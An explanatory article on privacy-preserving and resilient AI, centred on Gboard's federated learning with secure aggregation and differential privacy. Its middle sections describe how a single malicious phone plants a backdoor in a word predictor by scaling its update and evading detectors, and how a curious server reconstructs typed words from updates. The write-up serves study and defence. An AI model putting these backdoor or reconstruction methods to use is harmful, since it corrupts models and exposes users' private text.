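# Resilient and Privacy-Preserving AI Systems and Their Role in Safety

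## What resilience and privacy mean for an AI system

An AI system is resilient if it keeps working under failure or attack, or at least degrades and recovers in a way its operators planned for. It preserves privacy if people can train and use it without exposing the personal or confidential information that goes into it. The study of resilience developed mostly in distributed computing and computer security, and that of privacy in statistics and cryptography. The two concerns overlap in AI because one set of machines, often belonging to an outside company, may hold the model, the training data and the users' questions.

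An AI system can come under pressure from disruption, attacks and restrictions on data. Disruption is unintended, as when a power cut at a data centre takes down the chatbot that answers a shop's customers. Attacks are deliberate. *Security and Privacy of AI* (Cavallaro and De Cristofaro, 2023) describes a grey rectangle placed on a road sign to make a camera system misread it. The rectangle is in plain view, and it works because the attacker designed its pattern to fool the model. Restrictions on data are more ordinary. For example, one hospital may want to build a model that reads X-rays, but patient confidentiality stops another hospital from handing over the X-rays it holds.

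Security engineers sort the resulting damage into losses of confidentiality (someone learns what they should not), integrity (data or outputs are wrong) and availability (the system is not there when people need it). The power cut harms availability, the road sign harms integrity, and a leak of the X-rays would harm confidentiality. Apostol Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists misuse as a further aim an attacker may have, meaning getting round the owner's restrictions on what a generative system will produce. Misuse fits badly under the older headings because a model can give someone a recipe for a poison even when the system is running, the answer is accurate and everybody's data is safe.

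Privacy overlaps with confidentiality and goes beyond it. *Security & Privacy*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine-learning systems, gives the example of a language model that learns from medical transcripts, memorises snippets of patients' conversations, and later repeats them to a member of the public through a chatbot. This leak involves no break-in, and encrypting the stored transcripts would not prevent it, because the chatbot reveals the snippets in its normal output. Preventing such leaks requires a definition of privacy that applies to outputs.

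### Differential privacy

Suppose a clinic publishes the number of its patients who have diabetes. The figure is 99 on Monday and 100 on Tuesday, after one new patient, Ana, registers. Anyone who knows that Ana registered now knows her diagnosis, although the clinic released only totals. Differential privacy (DP) addresses this by adding enough random noise to what the clinic releases to obscure whether any one person is in the data.

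The definition concerns a randomised procedure M that takes in a dataset and gives out an answer, which may be a count, a table or all the parameters of a trained model. Take any two datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair, in either order, and for every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

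With Ana's record included, the probability of any result an observer might see is therefore at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus δ. The parameters ε and δ make up the privacy budget, and smaller values mean more privacy. The factor e^ε grows exponentially, from about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 to 2.7 at ε = 1 and 148 at ε = 5, so a budget that looks modest may guarantee very little privacy.

The δ term allows for rare cases in which the bound fails, and it has to be tiny. A procedure that prints each of a million records in full with a probability of one in a million satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = one in a million. On average, it exposes one person per run. Practitioners therefore set δ well below one divided by the number of records.

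The clinic chooses ε = 0.5 and δ = 0. Because one person can change the count by at most 1, the standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution (symmetrical, with a sharp peak) of scale 1/ε, here 2. The published figure is therefore off by 2 on average. With Ana in the data, the true count is 100, and the chance of publishing 102 or more is 18.4%. Without her, the true count is 99, and the chance is 11.2%. The ratio is 1.65, or e^0.5, which is the most the definition permits. A reader who sees 102 therefore learns only a little about Ana. An error of two patients in a hundred hardly matters to the clinic, but the same noise would obscure the count at a village surgery with three diabetic patients.

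Losses add up over repeated releases, and the rules for adding them go by the name of composition. If the clinic answers the same question ten times with fresh noise, a reader can average the answers, and the standard deviation of the noise falls from 2.8 to 0.9. The basic rule is a sum: k releases at (ε, δ) each are together (kε, kδ)-private. Ten answers at 0.5 come to 5, and the permitted factor has gone from 1.65 to 148. For many small releases a finer theorem gives a much better total,

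ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

in exchange for an extra failure allowance δ′ on top of kδ. Ten thousand releases at ε = 0.001 come to 10 by the plain sum and to about 0.54 by this formula, with δ′ at one in a million. Private training of neural networks depends on accounting of this kind, since every training step touches the data and spends some of the budget. Once a result is out, on the other hand, nothing that anyone computes from it alone can weaken the guarantee.

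The guarantee also covers only one unit of data, and someone has to choose what counts as a unit. If it is a single record and Ana has ten records, the guarantee for Ana herself weakens from ε to 10ε (with δ at zero).

### The attack that differential privacy bounds

In membership inference, the attacker already has somebody's record and wants to know whether it was in a model's training data. Models tend to do better on examples they were trained on, so in the simplest version the attacker feeds in the record, measures the model's error, and guesses "member" if the error is unusually low. If the training set consists of the patients of an HIV clinic, a correct guess of "member" reveals the person's diagnosis.

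DP caps every test of this sort, including tests that nobody has invented yet, because "the outputs on which the attacker answers yes" is just one of the sets S in the definition. It follows that the rate of correct accusations is at most e^ε times the rate of false ones, plus δ. At ε = 0.5 and negligible δ, an attacker who wrongly accuses 1% of outsiders can identify at most 1.65% of members. Another way to put it is to let the attacker start from even odds about Ana and ask how sure the output could possibly make them:

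| ε | Average error of the noisy count | Largest factor, e^ε | Highest confidence from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.65 | 62% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 148 | 99% |

These are worst cases, and a real attack may be far less successful than the bound allows. People who defend a large ε usually cite this gap. Their argument is fair, but it depends on the attacks known today, so it is no longer a proof of privacy.

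NIST notes that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used differential privacy (DP) successfully, but that a lack of standards makes claims about it hard to compare. For example, a vendor might promise that re-identifying a person in the database will be impossible. DP does not support that promise. It only limits how much including one person's data can change the odds of any given result. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, is meant to help readers judge such claims. DP also does not stop anyone from learning general facts. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can raise a smoker's premium whether or not she took part in it.

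### Threat models

DP protects Ana from people who read the output, but the clinic in the example still sees every record. Other tools protect data from whoever does the computing. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data and return an encrypted result that only the holder of the key can read. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another. Federated learning, which leaves the data with their holders, and trusted execution environments, which are sealed-off parts of a processor, serve a similar purpose. None of these tools limits what the result reveals, so two hospitals could compute an exact count under perfect encryption and still expose Ana when they publish it.

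The right tool therefore depends on the threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what the attacker can do, and who is trusted. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro classify attackers by their knowledge, from those who know the algorithm, the parameters and some training data to those who can only send inputs and see the outputs. They also distinguish attacks during training from attacks on the finished model, and passive attackers from active ones. A passive attacker ("honest but curious") follows the protocol but draws inferences from the data it sees, while an active attacker departs from the protocol. A protocol can be secure against a passive server but useless against an active one, so nobody can check a claim that a system is secure unless it specifies a threat model.

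Poisoning means corrupting the training data or the updates, and it may require little access. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro write it as one optimisation nested inside another. The victim picks the parameters that minimise the error on all the training data, clean and poisoned, and the attacker picks the poisoned examples so that the resulting parameters do badly on a chosen target. The attacker never touches the training code, because the victim's own training produces the harmful parameters. A backdoor attack instead aims for a model that behaves normally on clean inputs and gives the attacker's chosen output only when a trigger is present, so ordinary accuracy tests can miss it.

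Threat models also go out of date. NIST (2026) has published a draft of its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, open for comment until 18 December 2026. The draft focuses on agentic systems, meaning AI that takes actions on its own.

### Crashes and Byzantine failures

When many machines or people train a model together, the threat model has to cover the participants too. A mild assumption is that they can only crash. A crashed machine stops sending messages, and the others continue without it after a timeout. A Byzantine participant may send anything, including different messages to different partners. The name comes from a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors, but the term also covers faults without malice, such as a chip that returns wrong sums without an error message.

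Suppose five machines each report a number to be averaged, and four of them report 9, 10, 10 and 11. If the fifth crashes, the average of the rest is 10 and no harm follows. If it sends 1,000, the average is 208, but the median is still 10. Robust aggregation rules, such as taking the median, limit the influence of outliers in this way. An attacker who controls the fifth machine could instead send 14, which looks like ordinary variation but moves the average to 10.8, and could do so again in every round. Standard protocols that keep copies of a service in agreement also need more copies to tolerate Byzantine failures, in which a faulty copy can behave arbitrarily, than to tolerate crashes. They need 3f + 1 copies for f Byzantine failures and 2f + 1 for f crashes. Taking a median also requires comparing the individual numbers, which a system that reveals only their sum does not allow.

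### Safety, and what the official frameworks ask for

Safety here covers preventing accidents, preventing misuse, and maintaining oversight, which means that people can still see what a system is doing and step in. NIST adopts a definition based on outcomes, under which a system should not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. But NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, also lists real-time monitoring and the ability to shut down or modify a misbehaving system among the practical approaches to safety.

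Resilience and privacy mostly protect against accidents and theft, but they can also hinder oversight. Privacy protections that stop outsiders from reading a conversation also stop them from monitoring it. A training run that survives the loss of any machine is harder to stop if no single party controls the machines.

NIST's voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists "secure and resilient" and "privacy-enhanced" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. A resilient system withstands unexpected adverse events, or keeps its functions and can "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". Security includes resilience, but also covers avoiding attacks and protecting against them. Robustness, which NIST lists under reliability, means steady performance in varied circumstances, though research on hostile participants uses the word more narrowly,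 for resistance to corrupted inputs, data or partners. For privacy, NIST recommends privacy-enhancing technologies but warns that they can reduce accuracy where data are sparse. It gives no rule for settling such trade-offs and leaves them to the values at stake in each case. The framework is under revision, but the changes it attributes to the White House plan of July 2025 concern misinformation, diversity and climate change, not resilience or privacy.

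Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, treats faults, attacks and data leaks as design problems for high-risk systems, such as those for biometric identification or hiring. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. The systems must also resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers' measures must include defences against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality.

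The Article requires an "appropriate" level of resilience, with benchmarks to follow. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) find legal shortcomings in the provision.

None of this applies yet, because the European Union postponed the high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 15. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already on the market by then fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Commission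 may also limit Article 15 for some regulated products where other EU law protects people equally well.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act treats confidentiality as a security matter and does not otherwise address privacy. Personal data remain under the EU's data protection law. The amended Act connects security and privacy in a new Article 4a, on checking high-risk systems for bias. Such a check may need sensitive data, for instance on ethnicity or health, that developers normally may not process. Article 4a allows them to process these data as an exception if synthetic or anonymised data would not suffice, if they apply state-of-the-art security and privacy-preserving measures, and if they delete the data once the bias is corrected.

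## Google's phone keyboard and learning from text that stays on the phone

Gboard, Google's keyboard app for phones, had over a billion installs in 2018, according to *Applied Federated Learning* (2018), and comes pre-installed on many Android handsets. It suggests the next word as a person types. The best training data for this is what people really type, and much of that is private. Google therefore trains the suggestion model by federated learning, in which the text stays on the phone and the phone sends back only changes to the model. The federated model did better than one Google had trained on its servers.

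The model is tiny by current standards. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with a single layer of 670 recurrent units, which process a sentence word by word, and 2.4 to 4.4 million parameters, depending on the vocabulary. A phone can train a model of that size while it charges.

### One training round

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google organises training into rounds. A phone checks in with the server only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi, so that its owner notices nothing. Tens of thousands of phones may check in during the same window. The server picks a few hundred and tells the others when to try again. It sends each chosen phone the current model, which the phone trains on its own stored text. The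 phone then returns an update, which is the difference between the new parameters and the old ones. The server adds the average of the updates to the model, and the next round starts from the result. Training a model usually takes several thousand rounds.

The averaging step is called federated averaging. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, write it as

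w_{t+1} = w_t + η · (Σ_k n_k Δ_k) / (Σ_k n_k)

where w_t stands for the model's parameters in round t, Δ_k for the update from phone k, n_k for the number of training examples on that phone, and η for a step size that the server sets. The sums run over the phones in the round. Suppose that η is 1, that one phone holds 30 sentences and another holds 10, and that training raises some parameter by 0.1 on the first phone and by 0.5 on the second. The shared parameter then rises by (30 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.5) / 40, or 0.2.

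Phones often drop out of a round because their owners unplug them or walk out of Wi-Fi range. The server ignores phones that do not report in time. If enough others report, the round counts. Otherwise, the server abandons it and starts again from the last completed model. If one of Google's machines that collect updates fails, the round loses only the phones connected to that machine. These machines hold individual updates in memory and never write them to disk, so an intruder would find no stored log of them.

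Google's engineers monitor this process without seeing any text. Phones report how long training ran, how much memory it used and which errors occurred, and automatic monitors alert the engineers when these figures drift from normal. Through this monitoring, the engineers found that some phones were training when they should not have been, and that far more phones were dropping out than expected. However, they cannot tell from these figures whether an update teaches the model something harmful.

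### What one update reveals

An update contains no text, but it depends on the text a person typed. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, pointed out that common language models have parameters tied to particular words, so the pattern of changes could reveal which words a person had typed. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, built an attack that exploits this weakness and tested it on the model they extracted from Gboard. Their threat model assumes that every phone behaves properly and that the attacker is an honest-but-curious server, which keeps both the model it sent to a phone and the model that came back.

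The last layer of the model has one adjustable number, a bias, for each of the 9,502 entries in its dictionary. If the model gives word k probability p_k of coming next, the slope of the error with respect to that word's bias is negative (p_k − 1) when the person types k and positive (p_k) when they type something else. Training moves each bias against its slope, so over a whole message the biases of absent words can only fall, while those of typed words usually rise. The attacker subtracts the biases before training from those after it and picks out the words whose biases rose. For the test sentence "learning online is not so private", only the biases of its six words rose.

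This gives the words without their order, which the attacker can recover using the updated model. The attacker feeds it the start of a sentence and one recovered word, adds the most probable next word from the recovered set, and repeats until the sentence is complete. Doing this for every recovered word produces too many sentences. Training on a sentence makes it more probable, so the attacker keeps the sentences whose probability rose most between the old model and the updated one.

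Suliman and Leith tested this on a public collection of American text messages, giving each simulated phone between 16 and 256 four-word sentences. Word recovery was accurate at every size, whether training was short or long. The attack mostly failed to recover names and slang, because every word outside the dictionary is replaced with the same "unknown" marker. Sentence recovery was better when the phone made many training passes over its data, although the attacker could sometimes compensate for a single pass by exaggerating the difference between the two models.

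The researchers also tried adding noise on the phone. Adding it at each training step hardly helped, because the typed words still stood out by the size of their changes. Adding high levels of noise once to the finished update stopped the attack but also ruined the model. These tests used uncalibrated noise on single updates, so they don't show whether the differential privacy that Google applies to the averaged updates protects people from someone who inspects the finished model. The experiment ran on the researchers' own machines, so it exposed no one's real typing. But it shows that keeping text on the phone is weak protection against a server that can inspect a single phone's update.

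### Adding up numbers that nobody can see

Federated averaging uses only the sum of the phones' updates, so the server does not need to see individual ones. Secure aggregation is a protocol that gives the server this sum while hiding the individual updates. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues described it in 2016, and a fuller version followed in 2017. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) lists the protocol's five exchanges: the phones publish keys, distribute shares of their secrets, send masked updates, check that they agree on which phones are still present, and help the server unmask the sum.

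Suppose three phones, belonging to Ana, Ben and Carla, each have an update that is a single number: 12, 7 and 20. All sums wrap around at 100, so 123 becomes 23 and −15 becomes 85. Each pair of phones agrees on a random mask, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. Ana and Ben share the mask 40, Ana and Carla share 71, and Ben and Carla share 18. Each phone also adds its own private random mask.

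| Phone | Update | Pairwise masks | Private mask | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | +40, +71 | +5 | 28 |
| Ben | 7 | −40, +18 | +61 | 46 |
| Carla | 20 | −71, −18 | +33 | 64 |

The numbers in the last column look random to the server. If all three arrive, the pairwise masks cancel when the server adds them up, and the total is 138, which wraps to 38. Once the server learns the private masks, which total 99, it subtracts them and gets −61, which wraps to 39, the true sum of 12, 7 and 20.

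If Carla's phone loses its connection before it sends anything, the server has only 28 and 46, which add up to 74. The mask between Ana and Ben still cancels, but the masks they each shared with Carla (71 and 18) don't, and the server can't use the total without knowing those two masks.

Secret sharing solves this problem. Carla's phone derived both of its pairwise masks from one secret key, say 57. Before the updates went out, it split this key into shares by drawing a line that starts at 57 with a random slope, say 30, with the arithmetic wrapping at 101 this time. It gave Ana's phone the height of the line at 1, which is 87, and Ben's phone the height at 2, which is 117 and wraps to 16. Neither phone can work out the key from its own share, because a line through a single point could start anywhere. Two points determine the line, so the server can combine the shares to compute 2 × 87 −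 16 = 158, which wraps to 57, and use Carla's key to work out the masks 71 and 18. Ana's and Ben's phones could have sent the server those two masks directly, but in a round with hundreds of phones, some of those that know a mask will have dropped out as well.

The phones shared their private masks in the same way, so the server also recovers Ana's 5 and Ben's 61. It subtracts all the masks and gets 74 − 71 − 18 − 5 − 61 = −81, which wraps to 19, the sum of the two remaining updates, 12 and 7. The server can compute this sum even though Carla left, and it has not seen either update on its own.

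The private masks protect the update of a phone that is slow but has not dropped out. Suppose Carla's number arrives after the server has already rebuilt her pairwise masks. Without a private mask, the late number would be 31, and the server could add back 71 and 18 to read her update, 20. With the private mask, the server gets 53, which is her update plus a mask of 33. Honest phones will hand over shares of Carla's key or shares of her private mask, but never both, so the server must count her as either absent or present and cannot remove both kinds of mask.

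Pairwise masks alone are perfectly private, but the server can't recover the sum if even one phone drops out. Secret sharing solves this but could expose the data of a phone that is merely slow, so each phone also adds a private mask. The number of phones that must stay to the end depends on the threat model. It is more than half if the server follows the protocol but may inspect what it receives, two-thirds if the server may misreport which phones dropped out, and four-fifths if it can also read the memory of some phones. The designers' main setting tolerates the loss of up to a third of the phones. For about a thousand phones and a million parameters, each phone sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without the protocol. Rebuilding the masks of lost phones is the main obstacle to larger rounds, according to *LightSecAgg* (2021), which proposes a lighter design.

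Phones cannot contact one another directly, so they exchange keys through the server. A server that cheats at this stage can pose as the other phones. It could invent everyone in the round except Ana, then subtract the invented updates from the sum to reveal hers. The designers accepted this risk because the key exchange is a small piece of code that outsiders could audit or that a trusted execution environment (TEE) could run. Suliman and Leith object that if Google runs both the server and the key system, users must trust Google to be honest, which federated learning was meant to make unnecessary. They are right about a server that actively cheats. The protocol still stops their own attack, which needs only a server that follows the protocol but inspects the data it receives. It also protects against a thief who breaks in after the keys have been exchanged.

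Google took years to switch the protocol on for Gboard's language models. The 2019 system paper describes a working implementation, but Suliman and Leith reported in October 2022 that Gboard was not using it. In 2023 Xu and colleagues trained two next-word models with it, for English in the United States and Spanish in Spain, and found that training with it was notably slower.

### Noise that lasts for thousands of rounds

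The finished model goes out to millions of phones, and secure aggregation does not stop it from repeating a phrase that one person typed. Google uses differential privacy (DP) to limit this risk, with the device as the unit of protection. The two datasets in the definition of DP therefore differ by everything one phone contributes throughout training, which gives a stronger guarantee than protecting a single sentence.

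Each phone treats its update as one long vector and shrinks it if its length exceeds a limit C. This step, called clipping, limits the effect of any one phone. The server adds up the clipped updates, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation z × C, and divides by the number of phones. For British English, Xu and colleagues set C to 5. With z = 7 and 6,500 phones in a round, the noise has a standard deviation of 35 in the sum but only about 0.005 in the average. A round of 500 phones with z = 0.54 would have the same noise in the average, and the models were about equally accurate. In the larger round, however, the noise masking each phone's update in the sum is thirteen times as large. A company with enough phones can therefore use more computing time to increase privacy while keeping about the same accuracy.

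Extending the guarantee to a whole training run is harder. The standard method requires the server to choose participants at random, so that an observer cannot be sure whether Ana's phone took part. Google cannot promise random selection, because phones join when they happen to be charging. It uses an algorithm called DP-FTRL, which adds noise to the running total of all updates so far and reuses that noise in later totals. The algorithm sums the updates in blocks of one, two, four, eight rounds and so on, adds noise once to each block's sum, and builds the totals from these noisy sums. The total after seven rounds combines the blocks 1–4, 5–6 and 7, so it contains three draws of noise. Even after a thousand rounds, no total needs more than ten draws, whereas fresh noise in every round would add up to a thousand. Each round belongs to only a few blocks, so a phone that takes part once changes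 only a few noisy sums, even though its update counts toward every later total.

The more often a phone takes part, the more block sums it changes, so the privacy guarantee depends on how rarely it returns. Google put a timer in the app that makes a phone wait before it may join again. For Spanish in Spain, a 24-hour wait kept a phone's appearances at least 313 rounds apart, and a 144-hour wait raised that minimum to 526 rounds. Xu and colleagues also trained the models on public web pages first, which saved about a thousand rounds of training on private text.

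They report the privacy budget as a single number ρ, from a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy, in which privacy losses add up. A standard formula, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), converts this budget to an (ε, δ)-privacy guarantee. The last column below applies the formula with δ set to one in ten billion. Slightly more precise accounting gives lower values of ε.

| Next-word model | Estimated phones | Most rounds per phone | Model it replaced | Change in accuracy | ρ | ε |
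|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, Germany | 3.2 million | 4 | Word-sequence counts | +12.5% | 0.48 | 7.1 |
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.8 million | 8 | Word-sequence counts | +7.8% | 1.86 | 14.9 |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.2 million | 3 | Earlier private network | +0.5% | 0.35 | 6.0 |
| English, India | 7.7 million | 6 | Network without DP | +0.4% | 1.14 | 11.4 |
| English, US | 13 million | 7 | Network without DP | +0.1% | 1.31 | 12.3 |
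| English, US, with secure aggregation | 15 million | 2 | Network without DP | +0.2% | 0.25 | 5.0 |

The large gains in Germany and Portugal come from replacing simple statistics with a neural network, so they are weak evidence of how privacy affects quality. The rows for English are better evidence because a private network replaced an ordinary one. Accuracy rose by a fraction of a percent, although American users picked the suggestions slightly less often (0.39% less without secure aggregation, 0.30% less with it). These live tests compared successive product versions, which may differ in more than the noise added for privacy. Still, the results make it hard to claim that privacy made the keyboard much worse.

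Portugal has the weakest privacy guarantee and the fewest phones. Each round used 6,500 of about 830,000 phones, so the same phones had to come back up to eight times. As in the earlier example of the village surgery, small groups get less privacy for the same accuracy.

How much protection an ε of 5 to 15 gives is open to dispute. Xu and colleagues note that all their budgets are tighter than the one the US Census Bureau used, which had ρ above 2.6, but that budget was itself a compromise. For the models that re-rank words during typing, they give ε directly, mostly 9.01. At that value, one phone's data could in principle make some output about 8,000 times as probable, so as a worst-case bound it rules out very little. The guarantee's strengths are that it covers a phone's entire contribution and has an extremely small δ. However, it leaves out the privacy loss from a modest amount of tuning,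 and it depends on Google's server to add the noise. Google now requires DP for every new neural language model in Gboard.

In *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) expected Google to rely more on trusted execution environments (TEEs), a type of secure hardware, for larger, generative features. Users could then place some of their trust in that hardware instead of in the people who run the server.

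### One malicious phone

The protections described so far guard people against the server and anyone who inspects the model, but an attacker may also control some of the phones. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that a single participant can plant a backdoor in a word predictor, so that it works normally but completes a chosen phrase with a chosen word, such as "search online using" with "Bing". A person who types the phrase then sees the attacker's suggestion, with no sign of tampering.

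If the attacker only trains on doctored sentences, averaging with the other updates dilutes the effect. The attacker therefore sends an exaggerated update. Let G be the current shared model and X the backdoored model meant to replace it. If the averaging step divides each update by 100, the attacker sends 100 × (X − G), which the division reduces to X − G. Late in training the honest updates are small and tend to cancel out, so the new shared model is approximately G + (X − G), which is X.

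Bagdasaryan and colleagues simulated this with public posts from 83,293 Reddit users, treating each user as a phone and choosing 100 per round. One attacker who took part in a single round immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on ordinary text. Even a poorly chosen backdoor lasted for more than 20 rounds. Ten backdoors planted together each worked at least 90% of the time. When the attacker controlled 0.01% of the participants, or eight users, the average success rate over 100 rounds was 50%. One of those eight would be chosen only about once in 100 rounds, so the effect must persist long after the attacker takes part. Attackers who could only corrupt the training text needed to control far more participants. The paper puts the number at 400 in one place and 2.5% of participants (about 2,000) in another.

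Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2023) misreport these findings in a later position paper, *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning*. They write that two compromised phones planted a backdoor with 94% success in a keyboard protected by secure aggregation and DP, and that Suliman and Leith repeated the attack on Gboard at production scale. The original experiment used one attacker or eight, in a simulation on Reddit posts. In that paper, 94% is the share of the model's weights that represent individual words. Suliman and Leith reconstructed text from the server's side, without planting a backdoor or using a malicious phone. Neither experiment involved an attack on the live keyboard.

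Secure aggregation makes the backdoor harder to catch. An update multiplied by 100 would stand out if the server could inspect it, but the server receives only the sum of the updates, so it cannot determine which phone sent an abnormal one or whether any did. *SAFELearning* (2021), which proposes a way to make backdoors detectable under secure aggregation, adds that the server often has no test data to check the result. Hiding individual updates therefore stops a curious server from carrying out Suliman and Leith's attack, but it also helps a hostile phone conceal the attack described by Bagdasaryan and colleagues.

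Letting the server inspect individual updates would help less than one might hope. People type very differently, so honest updates vary widely, and federated learning is meant to use that variety. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also trained their backdoored model to stay within the normal range, and it got past several detectors. Taking a median of the updates, a form of robust aggregation, reduced the word predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% with no attacker present.

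### Limiting what a phone can send

Clipping limits every update to a maximum length C, so nobody can multiply theirs by 100. This defence doesn't require judging an update's content. Sun and colleagues, several of them at Google, tested it on handwritten digits from 3,383 writers, with 30 writers per round. In every round, an attacker tried to make the model read certain people's sevens as ones. Most honest updates had a length below 2. A limit of 3 largely stopped the attack, with almost no loss of accuracy. A limit of 5 was not enough, but adding a little Gaussian noise helped. The amount of noise was too small to give a real privacy guarantee.

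Bagdasaryan and colleagues had been less optimistic about the same defences. In their word predictor, with 1,000 participants per round, the backdoor still worked for some phrases when 5% of the participants were malicious, and settings strict enough to stop it also damaged the model. The two results are compatible, since one concerns digits and the other language, and 5% is a large share. For Spanish in Spain, it would be about 210,000 phones. Gboard's rounds are also much bigger than in either experiment. With C = 5 and 6,500 phones, one clipped update can shift the average by less than 0.001. This suggests that a lone attacker would have little effect, though neither team tested its attack at Gboard's settings.

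Clipping limits the size of a phone's update only if the phone actually does it. In Gboard the clipping code runs on the phone, and Xu and colleagues guarantee privacy only for devices that behave as intended. A server that receives updates one by one can reject any that are too long, but under secure aggregation it can't check their individual lengths. The wrap-around point has to be high enough for the sum of thousands of clipped updates, so a phone that skips clipping can send an update as large as that whole sum. The two models that Google trained with secure aggregation therefore have stronger protection against a server that tries to inspect individual updates, but a weaker check on phones that skip clipping.

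Cryptography may be able to restore the check. The phone would send its hidden update with a range proof, which lets the server verify that the update's values are within the permitted limits without learning the values. Sun and colleagues thought this was possible in principle, but in 2019 nobody had made it efficient enough for updates with millions of parameters and thousands of senders. A range proof also checks only the size of an update, so a small malicious update would still pass, and an attacker with many phones could send many of them.

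Google relies on attestation in the meantime. Android can confirm to the server that a phone and its app are genuine, which makes it harder for someone to join with altered software that skips the clipping. Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues say their design does not address attacks that use unmodified phones. Someone could fill a room with such phones and type the same slogan into all of them, and they would pass the check.

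## The proven limit on combining privacy with resistance to hostile participants

Under secure aggregation, Gboard's server cannot pick out a hostile phone because it receives only the sum of the updates. In another design, called local differential privacy (local DP), the server receives every update, but each phone first adds enough noise to its own update to protect its owner. Nobody except Ana ever holds her data without noise. The server could then compare the updates and limit the influence of unusual ones, but the noise makes honest updates look unusual too. In 2023, researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, proved that this reduces accuracy no matter how the server combines the updates.

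### How noise hides an outlier

Suppose ten participants each send one number, and a server has to estimate the average of the honest participants' numbers. Nine are honest and send 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12, which average 10. The tenth is hostile and sends 40. The mean of all ten is 13, which is higher than anything an honest participant sent, while the median is still 10. A trimmed mean, which here drops the highest and lowest numbers and averages the rest, gives 10.25. It would give the same result if the attacker had sent 1,000.

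If the honest participants now add random noise with a standard deviation of about 20, their numbers might become 24, −13, 43, 3, −24, 19, 32, −4 and 10. These still average 10 because the noise happens to cancel out in this example. The attacker adds no noise and sends 40 again.

| Numbers the server receives | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine honest, no noise | 10 | 10 | 10 |
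| Nine honest and the hostile 40, no noise | 13 | 10 | 10.25 |
| Nine honest, with noise | 10 | 10 | 10.1 |
| Nine honest with noise, and the hostile 40 | 13 | 14.5 | 13.9 |

With noise, the two robust rules do worse than the plain mean. The hostile participant's 40 is no longer the largest number, so the trimmed mean discards an honest participant's 43 and keeps the 40. The median moves because adding a high number shifts the middle of the list halfway to the next number up, which is now 19 instead of another 10.

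Adding participants would not solve this problem if the share of attackers stayed the same. Random noise averages out in a large group, but attackers can all push the result in the same direction.

### What a robust rule promises

A model update is a list of numbers, one for each parameter. The simplest robust rules take the median or trimmed mean of each parameter separately. Others treat each whole update as a point in space. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, and Krum picks the update closest to its nearest neighbours. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that all four rules meet a standard called (f, κ)-robustness.

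Let n be the number of participants and f the largest number that may be hostile, which must be less than half. The server does not know who is hostile, so the standard considers every group S of n − f participants, any of which might be the honest ones. Writing x̄_S for the group's average, the rule's output F must satisfy

‖F − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖x_i − x̄_S‖² over the group)

The right-hand side is κ times the group's variance, so the rule only has to be accurate when honest participants send similar updates. Privacy noise makes the updates less similar. Noise with variance σ² in each of d parameters adds about dσ² to the variance, and d can be in the millions.

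A stricter standard replaces the total variance with the variance along the direction in which the updates differ most. Independent noise spreads over all d directions, so this variance can be up to d times smaller than the total. Rules that meet the stricter standard therefore lose much less accuracy to privacy noise, but they are harder to compute.

### The lower bound

The proof is the work of Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*. In their setting, the server is honest but curious, each honest participant holds m records, and everything that participant sends must be (ε, δ)-private with respect to each record. Even for the simple task of estimating an average, the squared error is then at least of order

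d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²

If every participant holds one record and η stands for the hostile share f/n, this becomes

η/ε² + d/(ε²n) + ηG²

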